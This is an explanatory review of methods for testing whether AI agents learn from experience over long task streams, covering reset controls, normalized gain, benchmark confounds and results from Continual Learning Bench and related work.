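# Testing whether AI agents adapt to new information over long horizons: methods and pitfalls

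## What adaptation means for an AI agent, and why it is hard to measure

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop, using tools and reading the results, to complete a task. Agents now work for hours or days at a time and encounter facts, rules and feedback that were not in their training data, such as a company's naming conventions, a user's corrections or the oddities of one database. An agent adapts when information it encounters during a deployment or test improves its performance later in that same deployment or test. For example, an agent has adapted if it needs ten queries to answer its first question about an unfamiliar database but only three to answer its twentieth, because it has learned what the columns mean. If it needs only three queries from the start, it is performing well but has not adapted.

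Adaptation is hard to measure mainly because researchers have to show that earlier experience caused a rise in score, not just record the rise. This requires comparing the agent with a copy that lacks the experience, on a test where the earlier work provides something useful for the later work.

### One agent over two sessions

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. A program assembles a prompt from instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a shell command. The program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model retains nothing between queries, so the program sends the whole history each time.

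That program is the harness, which *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines as the execution system around the model. Among other things, it controls what input the model receives, which tools the model may call and where the agent stores its state. Because the history grows with every tool call, the harness must also manage the context window, which is the limited amount of text the model can process at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

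*Context engineering* (He, 2026), a tutorial published by Anthropic, follows a research agent through two sessions. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had a library of eight synthetic review articles on organisms used in ageing research, each about 41,000 tokens long. Its first task was to compare four of the organisms and save the findings. The agent checked its memory folder, found nothing, ran keyword searches and opened four articles. Opening them increased its context from 3,296 to 168,218 tokens. It then wrote about 3,000 tokens of notes to a file.

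The second session began with an empty context and a larger task, a synthesis covering all eight organisms. The agent read its notes and opened only the four articles they did not cover. He also ran this session with an empty memory folder. In that run, the agent read all eight articles, and its context peaked at 333,977 tokens instead of 172,623. The model, task and tools were the same in both runs. The run with the empty folder is a reset control, in which the same agent does the same work after its memory is wiped. It is also a simple ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to measure its contribution. He ran each version once and counted files and tokens but did not grade the syntheses, so the comparison shows that the notes reduced reading, but not whether they improved the synthesis.

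A separate run showed compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary so that the agent can keep working within its context window. When the agent read all eight articles in one session, the harness replaced the history with a summary of 2,783 tokens. A search of the summary for six details found matches for three central facts but none for three obscure table values. The matches prove little, because the search looked for bare strings such as "18" and "60", which could match almost anything. The misses are better evidence of what was lost, because a number that appears nowhere in the summary is no longer in the context.

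### Where an agent can keep what it learns

In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk on measuring continual learning, Asawa (2026) lists three places where experience can persist. The first is the current context, which is available at once but loses detail with each compaction and disappears when the session ends. The second is external memory, such as notes and files, which survives the session but holds only what the agent chose to write down, and the agent has to find and reread it. The third is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Changing them affects all later behaviour and takes up no context, but requires further training.

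*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, puts all of this into one formula. Let θₙ be the weights after n updates, sₙ everything that the harness retains, and eₙ the experience available for learning. A learning update U then gives

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ).

If the weights stay fixed, the left side becomes (θₙ, sₙ₊₁). Only the retained material changes, so "learning" means that an unchanged model receives different text. *Continual Learning Exam* ran all its systems this way, and Asawa reports that the first release of his benchmark also compared only systems that manage context.

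Definitions of agent memory vary. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the model's weights and internal states. For tests of adaptation, it is more useful to define memory as anything the agent carries from one problem or session to the next, such as past text, notes, files or stored programs. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classifies memory by function: factual memory records knowledge about users and surroundings, experiential memory improves problem-solving, and working memory manages information within a single task. For example, a note that one table gives prices in cents is factual and useful only for that database, while a note to check the units before adding up a column is experiential and might also help with the next database.

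### What does and does not count as adaptation

Initial skill is what an agent can do from a fresh start. General benchmarks such as GAIA measure it because they present and score each problem independently.

Recalling stored facts is closer to adaptation but still separate from it. LoCoMo, a memory benchmark, tests agents with questions about long interaction histories, and an agent can answer them all without doing any later job better. Asawa describes an epidemiology task in which an agent with a notepad had definitions that applied to the task, but dismissed them because they seemed to come from a different study.

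Staying coherent over a long task is also different from adapting. An agent may keep track of its plan through ten hours of work yet do the last hour no better than the first. *Continual Learning Exam* makes this point about WildClawBench, where agents carry out long workflows across applications that keep their state. Persistent state lets the work continue, but it does not show that the agent has become more capable.

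Tests of adaptation therefore have one agent work through a stream, an ordered sequence of scored problems called instances.

### Two senses of search

"Search" has two meanings in this field, and they affect scores in different ways. Information search means looking up facts on the web, in a document collection or in the agent's own logs. For example, He's agent ran keyword searches over the articles. Solution search means making many attempts at a problem and keeping the best.

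*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 tasks of the second sort. Each task gave the agent a correct but deliberately mediocre program or other artifact, between 2 and 12 hours to improve it, and an automatic scorer. Every model made three independent runs per task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237 using the average of the three runs and 0.122 using the best of the three. Counting only the best run roughly halved the gap, even though no run passed anything to another.

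An agent can use information search instead of memory, looking up the same fact each time it needs it. Information search can also be how the agent remembers, if it searches its own old logs. To distinguish these cases, a researcher controls what the agent can look up. To control for solution search, the researcher gives each side of the comparison the same number of attempts.

### Other reasons for a rising score

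If an agent's success rate rises from 40% to 60% over a stream of tasks, the agent may have learned from experience, but several other things could also explain the rise.

An agent's success rate may rise over a sequence of tasks because the later tasks are easier. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, re-examined two memory methods on web-browsing tasks and found that task order strongly affected success even without memory. On two of the task sets, a memoryless agent's success rate started at around 75% and fell below 40% after task 150, because the default order ran from easy to hard. If the order were reversed, the same agent would appear to nearly double its success rate without learning anything. Order also changed how much memory helped. ReasoningBank, a method that stores lessons from past tasks, scored 1.5 points above the memoryless agent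 in the default order but 4.5 points below it in a shuffled order.

Scores also vary by chance. The 1.5-point advantage was not statistically significant over three runs (p = 0.23). On 180 tasks from one website, the best and worst of three identical runs without memory were 4.4 points apart. With ReasoningBank, the gap grew to 7.8 points, which makes sense because early luck affects what goes into the notes, and the agent uses those notes in later tasks.

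A third possibility is that the score rises without the agent learning anything from the stream, because the later instances cover material the model already knows well from training. An agent might also recognise a public dataset only after a few instances, and then rely on what it learned about that dataset in training. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by hiding facts that no model could know in advance. In its database task, for example, a column named "vrf" marks verified purchases, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods.

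Extra attempts can also look like learning. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent attempts a task twice, the second time with the record of its first attempt as memory and its weights unchanged. On the hard tasks of ALFWorld, a simulated household, every first attempt failed. Any success on the second attempt therefore counts as improvement, but a retry would sometimes succeed even without the record, so the fair comparison is a second attempt with an empty memory. The headline result of *Continual Learning Exam* is similarly ambiguous. Across 17 combinations of harness and model, completion rose by a median of 5.3 percentage points when agents received diagnostic feedback after a failure and could submit once more. Because agents got the feedback and the extra submission together, it is unclear how much each contributed to the rise.

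Finally, the agent may be replaying an answer that it stored when it saw the same instance before, or that it found leaked in a log or a web page. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) distinguishes replay from transfer by having an agent write itself a lesson after each episode, then testing the lesson on the original episode, close relatives of it, look-alike cases where it should not apply, and tasks the agent had already solved. Many lessons helped with the close relatives but did harm on the look-alikes. Memory could also accumulate errors, especially when improving the original episode was the only condition for keeping a lesson, so success on a repeated problem is weak evidence that a lesson is sound.

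### A high score without learning

Take two imaginary agents and a stream of five equally difficult instances, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, memory kept | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| Strong, memory wiped | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| Weak, memory kept | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 2.50 |
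| Weak, memory wiped | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.50 |

The strong agent scores higher on every instance and by 1.50 in total, but only the weak agent has learned. The weak agent's gain, its score with accumulated experience minus the score of its reset control, is 1.00, while the strong agent's is zero. The ranking also depends on the length of the stream. If the weak agent kept improving by 0.10 per instance until it reached a perfect score, its total would equal the strong agent's after 14 instances and exceed it from the fifteenth. Unequal difficulty can also hide learning. If each instance is harder than the one before, an agent that learns may show a flat curve while its reset control declines.

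The distinction between having a skill and acquiring one is older than language-model agents. Chollet (2019) proposed defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* paraphrases as how quickly it can learn new ones. He objected to ordinary scores because developers can raise them with enough built-in knowledge or training data, and the scores then reveal little about how well the system generalises. He argued that a fair test has to account for prior knowledge, experience and how much the new problems differ from the old, and he built a set of abstract puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to meet those requirements. Adaptation is narrower than intelligence in his sense, since an agent may learn one database thoroughly and nothing else, but his objection still applies, because the strong agent in the table already had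 the skill behind its 0.80 before the test began.

### Keeping old knowledge while taking in new

A second idea, the stability-plasticity trade-off, comes from research on neural networks. *Continual Learning Exam* recounts work from 1989 showing that when a network was trained on tasks in sequence, each update to the shared weights could overwrite what it had learned earlier. *FIRE* (2026) gives the usual definitions. Stability is the ability to preserve earlier knowledge, plasticity is the ability to adapt to new tasks, and increasing one tends to reduce the other. The review *Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks* (2018) discusses the same tension in the brain, which learns new skills without losing old ones.

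*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) contrasts catastrophic forgetting, where new learning damages old abilities, with loss of plasticity, where the accumulated effects of earlier learning leave the system less and less able to learn. A method can avoid forgetting by hardly learning, so researchers have to measure both forgetting and the ability to learn over time. One common measure of forgetting is backward transfer, the change in performance on old tasks after the system has learned new ones.

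An agent with fixed weights still has this problem, because it can occur in the agent's notes. Asawa describes a database that migrates partway through a stream, changing column names and data formats so that queries that once saved work now fail. This is drift, a change in the environment that makes some earlier information false or useless. The agent must discard the outdated information and keep the rest. Asawa also gives an example of a stability failure in sales forecasting. An agent interpreted its first feedback to mean that its forecast was too high, so it lowered the forecast. It then interpreted the next feedback to mean that the new forecast was too low, and returned to the original. If it had considered both observations together, it would have tried a forecast in between.

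### Why benchmarks that reset cannot detect adaptation

A typical benchmark gives an agent a task, records the score, and resets everything before the next task. In the notation of Asawa and colleagues, an agent that keeps its history Hₜ₋₁ responds to instance t with π(xₜ, Hₜ₋₁). The reset deletes that history, so the response becomes π(xₜ), which depends only on the current instance. Two agents that differ only in how well they learn from one task to the next will therefore get the same score, apart from chance, and no statistical analysis of the results can recover the difference. Huang and colleagues observe that most evaluations still use relatively short, isolated tasks of this kind.

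An agent can still adapt within a single long task, for instance by avoiding an error it encountered an hour earlier. But the final score doesn't separate this adaptation from everything else that affects performance. Li and colleagues point out that the same score may come from a good idea early in the run or from long trial and error.

Keeping an agent's memory between tasks is not enough to test adaptation either. Asawa's counterexample is a chain of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, where solving one problem does not particularly help with the next. A stream of tasks can show adaptation only if the tasks share some structure that the model does not already know, the agent gets feedback that lets it work out that structure, and its starting score leaves room to improve. Without these properties, even an excellent learner would score the same whether its memory was kept or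 wiped.

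## Sequences of related tasks, run with and without accumulated experience

Continual Learning Bench (Asawa et al., June 2026) runs each agent through the same stream of tasks twice, once with its memory kept and once with it reset as a control.

Earlier benchmarks also put tasks in sequence. *StreamBench* (2024) contrasted what models can do out of the box with how well agents improve from experience. LifelongAgentBench (2025) evaluates how agents accumulate knowledge over interdependent tasks in interactive environments, according to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026). Its designers organised the tasks around a predefined list of skills, such as named database and shell operations. Asawa and colleagues wanted to require agents to discover something that was neither listed in advance nor part of a model's general ability.

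### Building a stream with something to learn

Continual Learning Bench includes a task only if it meets the three conditions for showing adaptation: headroom (a starting score well below the maximum), a hidden structure that the instances share, and feedback that helps with later instances, such as error messages, failed tests or scores.

The six tasks contain 301 instances in total.

| Task | Instances | What an agent can learn | What earns reward |
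|---|---|---|---|
| Codebase adaptation | 19 | Layout, tests and conventions of two Python projects | Fixing a bug in few steps |
| Blind spectrum monitoring | 90 | Which radio channels have transmitters, including silent ones | Overlap between the reported and true occupied spectrum |
| Cohort studies | 20 | How patients' traits affect survival from a fictional disease | Better estimates than the study's overall average |
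| Database exploration | 40 | Table structure and data formats | Correct answers with few queries |
| Exploitable poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three types of opponent | Chips won |
| Sales prediction | 12 | Growth rates and price effects across three furniture stores | Small forecasting errors |

At least two authors reviewed each task, and then two or three experts in the field judged whether the work was realistic, whether knowledge from early steps was useful later, and whether improvement would be large enough to measure. The experts spent an average of 2.14 hours on each review cycle, and the authors revised the tasks based on their feedback.

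The experts agreed that the cohort studies had a learnable structure, but no agent extracted it, so expert approval does not guarantee that current agents can learn a task. Expert approval also does not establish how quickly a person would learn. Snorkel AI, a company that helped build the benchmark, is still working on human baselines for some of the tasks.

Most of the tasks also change partway through. The poker opponent switches style several times, and two of the styles return later, so an agent benefits from remembering them. In spectrum monitoring, the channels stay the same, but more of them become visible in stages. Drift is clearest in the database task.

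### Forty questions about one database

The database contains Amazon product reviews and covers 50,000 products in each of three categories: office products, electronics and musical instruments. The authors abbreviated the column names, mixed the price units and left electronics without a table of product attributes. They also added misleading columns, including an outdated average rating that covers only 30% of office products.

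An expert wrote 40 questions. For each one, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries before answering. A wrong answer scores zero, and a correct answer after q queries scores

r = 1 − q/15.

In question 8, the agent must count the verified purchases in electronics. An agent that has already learned the name of the reviews table and the meaning of the column "vrf" needs one query and scores 14/15, or 0.93. An agent starting fresh must first learn those facts, so it needs two or three queries and scores 0.87 or 0.80. Saving queries therefore adds at most 0.13 to the score, whereas answering correctly where the fresh agent fails could add more than 0.90. Asawa and colleagues report that on this task the fresh agent's reward often dropped to zero while the experienced agent's did not. Much of the benefit of experience thus came from avoiding failures.

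The database schema changes after question 20. Electronics gains a new price column with updated prices, but the old column remains, so an old query still runs and returns an outdated price without an error. Office products gains a column for verified purchases, with only 70% of its rows filled. In musical instruments, the review timestamp splits into year and month columns, and a new attributes table replaces the old one, which remains under a name ending in "_legacy".

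According to the benchmark's paper, the agent must detect the migration, but Asawa said in an August 2026 talk that the agent is told about it. Telling the agent makes the test easier, because it then only has to work out which of its facts are out of date.

### Gain and normalized gain

Asawa and colleagues call the run with memory stateful and the reset control stateless, so the gain on instance t is

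gₜ = rₜ(stateful) − rₜ(stateless).

Suppose the stateless reward on instance t is bₜ, which reflects both the agent's skill and the difficulty of the instance, and experience adds eₜ. The stateful reward is then bₜ + eₜ, so subtracting the stateless reward leaves eₜ, however hard the instance is. Random variation does not cancel, because it differs between runs.

The six tasks use different units, so the authors divide the average gain by the largest gain that was possible:

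normalized gain = (stateful mean − stateless mean) / (maximum − stateless mean).

For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 22.05 out of 40 on the database questions with experience and 8.20 without it. Its normalized gain was (22.05 − 8.20) / (40 − 8.20), or 43.6%. Richard Hake used the same kind of ratio in 1998 to compare physics courses whose students began with different levels of knowledge.

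The ratio can be misleading when the stateless score is already high, which is another reason for the headroom criterion. An agent that improves from 0.40 to 0.55 has a normalized gain of 0.15/0.60, or 0.25. One that improves from 0.95 to 0.97 has a normalized gain of 0.02/0.05, or 0.40, although its score rose by less than a seventh as much. Small headroom also magnifies measurement error. If the true stateless score in the second case were 0.96 instead of 0.95, the normalized gain would fall from 0.40 to 0.25. The same error of 0.01 in the first case would change the normalized gain only from 0.25 to 0.24.

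A low stateless score (the score without accumulated experience) can make an agent look like a good learner, so the paper also reports normalized reward, which uses GPT-5.4's stateless score as a fixed reference in place of the agent's own. An agent has to perform well, not just improve, to do well on this measure.

### Splitting gain into stability and plasticity

The paper also divides normalized gain into a stability part and a plasticity part, which add up to the whole. A variant is a stretch of the stream with constant conditions. The stability part comes from the first instance of each variant, where the agent has only older experience. The plasticity part comes from the other instances, where the agent has already had some feedback under the new conditions. Each part is the average gain on its instances, divided by the headroom and multiplied by their share of the stream.

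Suppose an agent's stateless mean on the database task is 0.20, which leaves headroom of 0.80. If the two halves count as two variants, only questions 1 and 21 contribute to stability. The agent has no experience at question 1, so its gain there is zero. At question 21 it relies on outdated facts and scores 0.20 below the control. It gains 0.40 on each of the other 38 questions. The stability part is then (−0.20/40)/0.80, or about −0.6%, and the plasticity part is (38 × 0.40/40)/0.80, or 47.5%.

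Stability in this example depends on a single question, so it is noisy. It also differs from retention in the usual sense, because it measures whether old knowledge helps under new conditions, not whether the agent can still do the old tasks.

Subject to that caution, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stable learning in the paper's experiments but adapted less well to new information. Full history and Claude Code had the most plastic learning.

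### Results for twelve systems

Asawa and colleagues tested six ways of keeping experience. Full history, which they call in-context learning, leaves the whole conversation in the context until the window is full. In the notepad system, the model keeps structured notes, which the harness inserts at the next step. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. ACE updates a playbook of lessons after each instance. Claude Code and Codex each keep one continuous conversation and compact it as it grows.

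Every system except Codex completed each task five times. The table shows the results with 95% confidence intervals, and the cost of one run through all six tasks.

| System | Model | Normalized gain (%) | Normalized reward (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 22.3 ± 4.1 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 19.0 ± 7.1 | $38.6 |
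| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | $18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 10.2 ± 4.4 | $49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 3.5 ± 5.7 | $31.5 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 8.0 ± 4.7 | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 6.6 | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 ± 3.0 | −0.2 ± 3.4 | $13.3 |
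| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 4.6 ± 2.7 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 8.0 ± 3.3 | $14.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | −5.6 ± 4.1 | $15.2 |

All twelve systems gained on average, but the best achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. The paper concludes that simply keeping the history outperforms dedicated memory systems, but the intervals support a weaker conclusion. The top five systems' intervals overlap, and the 1.5-point difference between full history and Claude Code has an interval of roughly ±6.7 points if the two errors are independent.

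Comparing systems that use the same model is cleaner. With GPT-5.4, full history and Mem0 were level in gain and cost, while ACE gained less than half as much and cost more than three times as much. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad scored slightly higher than full history. So no dedicated memory system clearly beat full history, and some were much worse. Explaining ACE's poor result would require ablations of its components.

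*SCLATE* (2026) reports better results for memory. It compares ten combinations of harness and memory on ten models, over 346 rounds of the MetaClaw benchmark. On every model, every combination with memory scored higher than the same harness without memory. But adding a separate memory system to the harness's own memory lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. Both benchmarks suggest that some memory is better than none, and that a more elaborate system may not improve on a simple one.

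A system can also have a high gain but a low reward. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had a gain of 18.2% but a reward of only 3.5%. One reason is the cohort task, where its stateless estimates were much worse than reporting the study average. Its notes improved the estimates, but not enough to match the average. In poker, its notes reduced its winnings from 317 big blinds (the standard betting unit) to 115.

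Poker also shows that general skill still affects results when the structure is hidden. With memory wiped, Sonnet 4.6 won about 2.6 big blinds per hand and GPT-5.4 about 1.1. Both were far below the estimated maximum of 9.49, so they had room to learn, but ranking them by reward would favour the model that was already better at poker.

### How much the ranking depends on a few instances

The overall score weights all tasks equally, however many instances each has. Dividing each task's total gain by its headroom shows how each task contributes to the averages.

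| Normalized gain (%) | Full history, Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | ACE, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebase adaptation | 22.6 | 5.6 | 17.6 |
| Blind spectrum monitoring | 24.0 | 34.9 | 0.0 |
| Cohort studies | 6.9 | −12.7 | 13.4 |
| Database exploration | 25.3 | 43.6 | 6.9 |
| Exploitable poker | 2.8 | 6.9 | 0.2 |
| Sales prediction | 70.9 | 65.1 | 13.4 |
| Average | 25.4 | 23.9 | 8.6 |

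Sales prediction has 12 of the 301 instances but accounts for nearly half of the leading score. Without it, full history would average 16.3% and Claude Code 15.6%. Claude Code learned more on three of the six tasks, so the overall ranking is a weak guide to which would learn better on a particular job.

*Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out another complication in the sales task. The task's working folder persists between instances, and the instructions encourage agents to save code, models and notes there. Asawa and colleagues intended this, but it gives every agent a second memory besides the one under test. A high gain for the notepad system, for example, could come partly from saved programs.

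Philip and colleagues also found leaks in the first release of the codebase task. Agents could find the fixes in later commits in the project's version history, and their copy of the project already included the grading tests. The overall results did not show whether any agent had used this material. If agents did, both the stateful and stateless scores would rise, leaving less room to measure learning.

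Asawa and colleagues ran the reset control once for each combination of task and system, compared with five stateful runs. In their per-task results, reward and gain have identical standard errors, so the gain's standard error does not include uncertainty in the control.

This could matter most in the cohort task, where the maximum total is 3.24. GPT-5.4's control run scored 0.38 for ACE and 1.38 for the notepad. With experience, ACE scored 0.76 and the notepad 0.48. The two systems differed by only 0.28 in reward but by 1.28 in gain, mostly because their controls differed. The notepad's normalized gain on this task was −48%. If it had been zero, the notepad's overall gain would have been about 16% instead of 7.8%. The controls may differ by chance or because the surrounding software affected the model even with an empty memory, and single runs are not enough to tell which.

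A more robust design averages several control runs. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) compares all methods that use the same model and stream against the mean of the same five stateless runs. The difference in gain between two methods then equals their difference in score, so chance variation in the control runs cannot change the ranking. However, if a memory system's software helps or hurts the model before any memories are stored, then with a shared control, that effect is counted as learning.

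Researchers can also calculate an interval for the difference between an agent's success rates with and without accumulated experience. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent based on Mistral Large had a success rate of 6.4% on 97 tasks without memory. Keeping its experience added 3.9 percentage points, with a paired interval from 0.8 to 7.2. This interval gives the uncertainty in the effect of experience directly, so readers don't have to work it out from separate intervals for each system.

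### What the leaderboard covers

In late November 2026, the public leaderboard of Asawa and colleagues still listed the same twelve systems, with no models newer than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Some figures had changed without explanation. Full history with Sonnet 4.6 was tied with Claude Code at a gain of 24.1%, ACE had dropped to 7.7%, and the notepad with GPT-5.4 had doubled to 15.6%. The tie is consistent with the overlapping intervals in the original results.

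None of the listed systems updates the model's weights. Asawa attributes this partly to the cost of computing hardware and partly to a shortage of methods he expects to work on realistic tasks. The same measure would apply to a system that did update its weights, since the reset control would restore the original weights before each instance.

### Longer streams

Most of the tasks have a few tens of instances, fewer than an agent might handle in a real job. Asawa and colleagues chose this length to limit cost, and Asawa has asked whether full history would still work over hundreds or thousands of instances.

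*Measure Learning at Steady State* (Bajaj, 2026) compared an agent that kept one continuous conversation with one that began a new conversation for each question, on a stream of 174 questions about a Formula 1 database, with no migration. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent that kept its history averaged 0.95 queries per question over the last 40 questions, compared with 4.6 to 5.6 in three control runs. It answered 74 of the 174 questions correctly, while the controls answered 65 to 67. With GPT-5.6 Terra, keeping the history reduced queries per question over the last 40 questions from 3.85 to 1.08 and raised correct answers over the whole stream from 63 to 87.

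Bajaj argues that short streams underestimate learning, because the saving in queries is largest near the end. But his figures suggest that the saving grew mostly because the control needed more queries on the later questions. Between the first and last 40 questions, the experienced Luna agent improved only from 1.23 to 0.95 queries per question, while the control he compares it with rose from 3.95 to 5.58. The control's rise accounts for 1.63 of the 1.91 queries by which the gap grew. The agent had learned most of what it needed by the second question, when it was already close to one query per question.

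Cost is a stronger reason to use longer streams, because keeping the history was cheaper than starting afresh early on but more expensive by the middle of the stream. Luna's context grew from about 4,000 to 95,000 tokens, and the full run cost $9.92, compared with about $4.50 for a control. Compaction held the context at about 25,000 to 32,000 tokens and kept most of the reduction in queries, but raised the cost to $12.73. Bajaj ran the experienced agent only once per model, so the differences in correct answers are less certain than the large differences in queries.

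### Mixed streams and newer models

Continual Learning Bench runs each task as a separate stream, so the agent's history contains only that task. Philip and colleagues interleaved all six tasks with 97 banking conversations from another benchmark, keeping the order within each task. They ran the resulting stream of 398 instances five times in different arrangements.

The experiment included three models newer than those on the leaderboard. The table shows average normalized gain over the same model with its memory wiped.

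| Model | One shared history | Separate histories | Separate memories of different types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.9% | 22.9% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.3% | 30.7% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.8% | 15.9% | 20.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.9% | 19.3% | 26.5% |

With one shared history, almost all the benefit of experience disappeared. In the other two conditions, the model read each new instance and, without task labels, assigned it to a group of related instances. Each group had its own memory. Keeping a separate full history for each group restored most of the benefit. Letting the model also choose among five kinds of memory, including statistical models for numerical data, increased the benefit further.

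Irrelevant text may have distracted the agents that used a shared history, but those agents could also keep less text. Each history was limited to 100,000 tokens and dropped its oldest messages first. The shared history had to cover all 398 instances within that limit, while each separate history had its own limit. Some of the improvement from separate histories could therefore come from greater total capacity. Philip and colleagues also chose the five kinds of memory while working with Continual Learning Bench, so any improvement due to that choice may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

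These results are not comparable with the original leaderboard, because Philip and colleagues closed the leaks in the codebase task, wiped the sales folder between instances and added the banking task. They do show that full history's success in the original benchmark depended on the agent receiving one kind of work at a time.

### Controlling how the tasks relate

Continual Learning Bench ensures that instances have something in common, but it does not vary how much they share. *AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) makes this the main variable. In its controlled streams, tasks are arranged so that partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier tasks are useful in later ones. The naive streams used for comparison do not guarantee this. The tasks cover coding, online research and language reasoning.

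Naive streams did little to distinguish memory designs, while controlled streams showed clearer differences in how well the designs took in and used new experience. Gains from memory were often small on naive streams and on held-out tasks, where memory could even reduce performance.

This matters for benchmarks that build streams from existing tasks, as *AgentStream* (2026) does. If several memory systems score about the same on such a stream, they may be equally good, or the stream may have contained nothing they could reuse. Running the same systems on a controlled stream helps distinguish these explanations. The comparison also helps show what caused a gain. If a memory system helps just as much when earlier tasks are irrelevant, the gain probably comes from something other than reusing solutions, such as reinforcing generally good habits.

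Naive streams can still show whether accumulated experience hurts performance. An agent at work will often encounter a problem that resembles an earlier one but needs a different solution, and a stream made only of tasks with reusable lessons would seldom test whether the agent can tell the difference.

### Professional tasks in five levels

*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, has 120 tasks across 89 professional roles. Each task consists of five assignments, called levels, in one role (600 levels in total), and an agent must pass each level to unlock the next. More than 50 professionals designed the tasks so that tools, data, strategies, users' preferences or professional rules from earlier levels matter in later ones. Agents work with simulated office applications, and a separate AI agent checks the results against criteria that the professionals wrote.

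The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks, with one chance to revise after each failure. The benchmark's developers interpret this as evidence that sustained learning is difficult for current agents. But an agent that learned nothing could produce similar figures. Suppose that it had a constant 76% chance of passing any level it reached. On average, it would pass

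(0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + 0.76⁴ + 0.76⁵) / 5,

or about 47% of the levels, and it would complete all five in 0.76⁵, or about 25%, of the tasks.

Real levels vary in difficulty, so this calculation shows only that completion rates alone cannot establish whether the agent learned. Locked levels make the figures harder to interpret, because failing the first level counts as failing all five, and only the more successful agents attempt the later ones.

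The exam could support a reset control, because researchers can start an agent at any level and supply the files it would have needed from earlier work. They could give level 4 to one agent that had completed the first three levels and to another that had the same files but no memory of producing them. A higher score for the experienced agent would be evidence of learning, since both agents would have the benefit of the files.

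## Tasks that return with new inputs, and tests on unseen tasks

An agent that solves the same problem twice may have learned the rule behind it or only stored the answer. Suppose a puzzle requires mirroring a grid from left to right. If the same grid returns, an agent that saved the correct output can copy it without knowing the rule. If the grid is different but the rule is the same, the saved output is useless, and the agent has to remember the rule or work it out again. Tasks that return with new inputs therefore test whether an agent has kept a skill, while tasks it has never seen test whether experience has made it better at that kind of work in general.

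*Continual Learning Bench* uses different questions about one database, so copying an old answer rarely helps, but it has no separate test on unfamiliar databases. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) separates recall from rule learning on a small scale. Some of its problems require recalling a fact stated in the text the model has read, while others require applying an invented rule that the text only demonstrates.

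### A stream of returning puzzles

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) builds a longer test from Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each task in the corpus is a hidden rule that turns one coloured grid into another, and the agent must infer the rule from pairs of grids called demonstrations. Software by Michael Hodel can generate new grids for all 400 training tasks in the first edition, ARC-AGI-1. *Continual-ARC* uses it to make a stream of 200 instances from 25 tasks, with eight different grids for each task.

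Up to four tasks are active at a time. A task typically appears for about three instances and then goes dormant while others take its place. The median gap before a task reappears is 5 instances, but a tenth of the gaps last 49 or more, and the longest lasts 141. Every instance shows an identifier for its task, because the same grid can be a valid input to two different rules. The agent therefore doesn't have to recognise an old problem, as it often would in a real job.

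The agent can submit an answer, after which it learns only whether the answer was correct, or it can pay for a demonstration. Each wrong answer and each demonstration costs 1, with a limit of eight of each. Failing an instance costs 16, however little feedback the agent used, so failing is never cheaper than asking for help. If w is the number of wrong answers and d the number of demonstrations, the charge c and the percentage of the budget used u are

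c = w + d if the agent solves the instance, and 16 if it does not,

u = 100 × c/16.

For example, an agent that solves an instance after three demonstrations and one wrong answer uses 4 units, or 25% of the budget. If it fails the next instance, that counts as 16 units, or 100%. It then has an average budget use of 62.5% and a solve rate of 50%. The solve rate alone would not distinguish an agent that remembers a rule from one that requests the same demonstrations every time.

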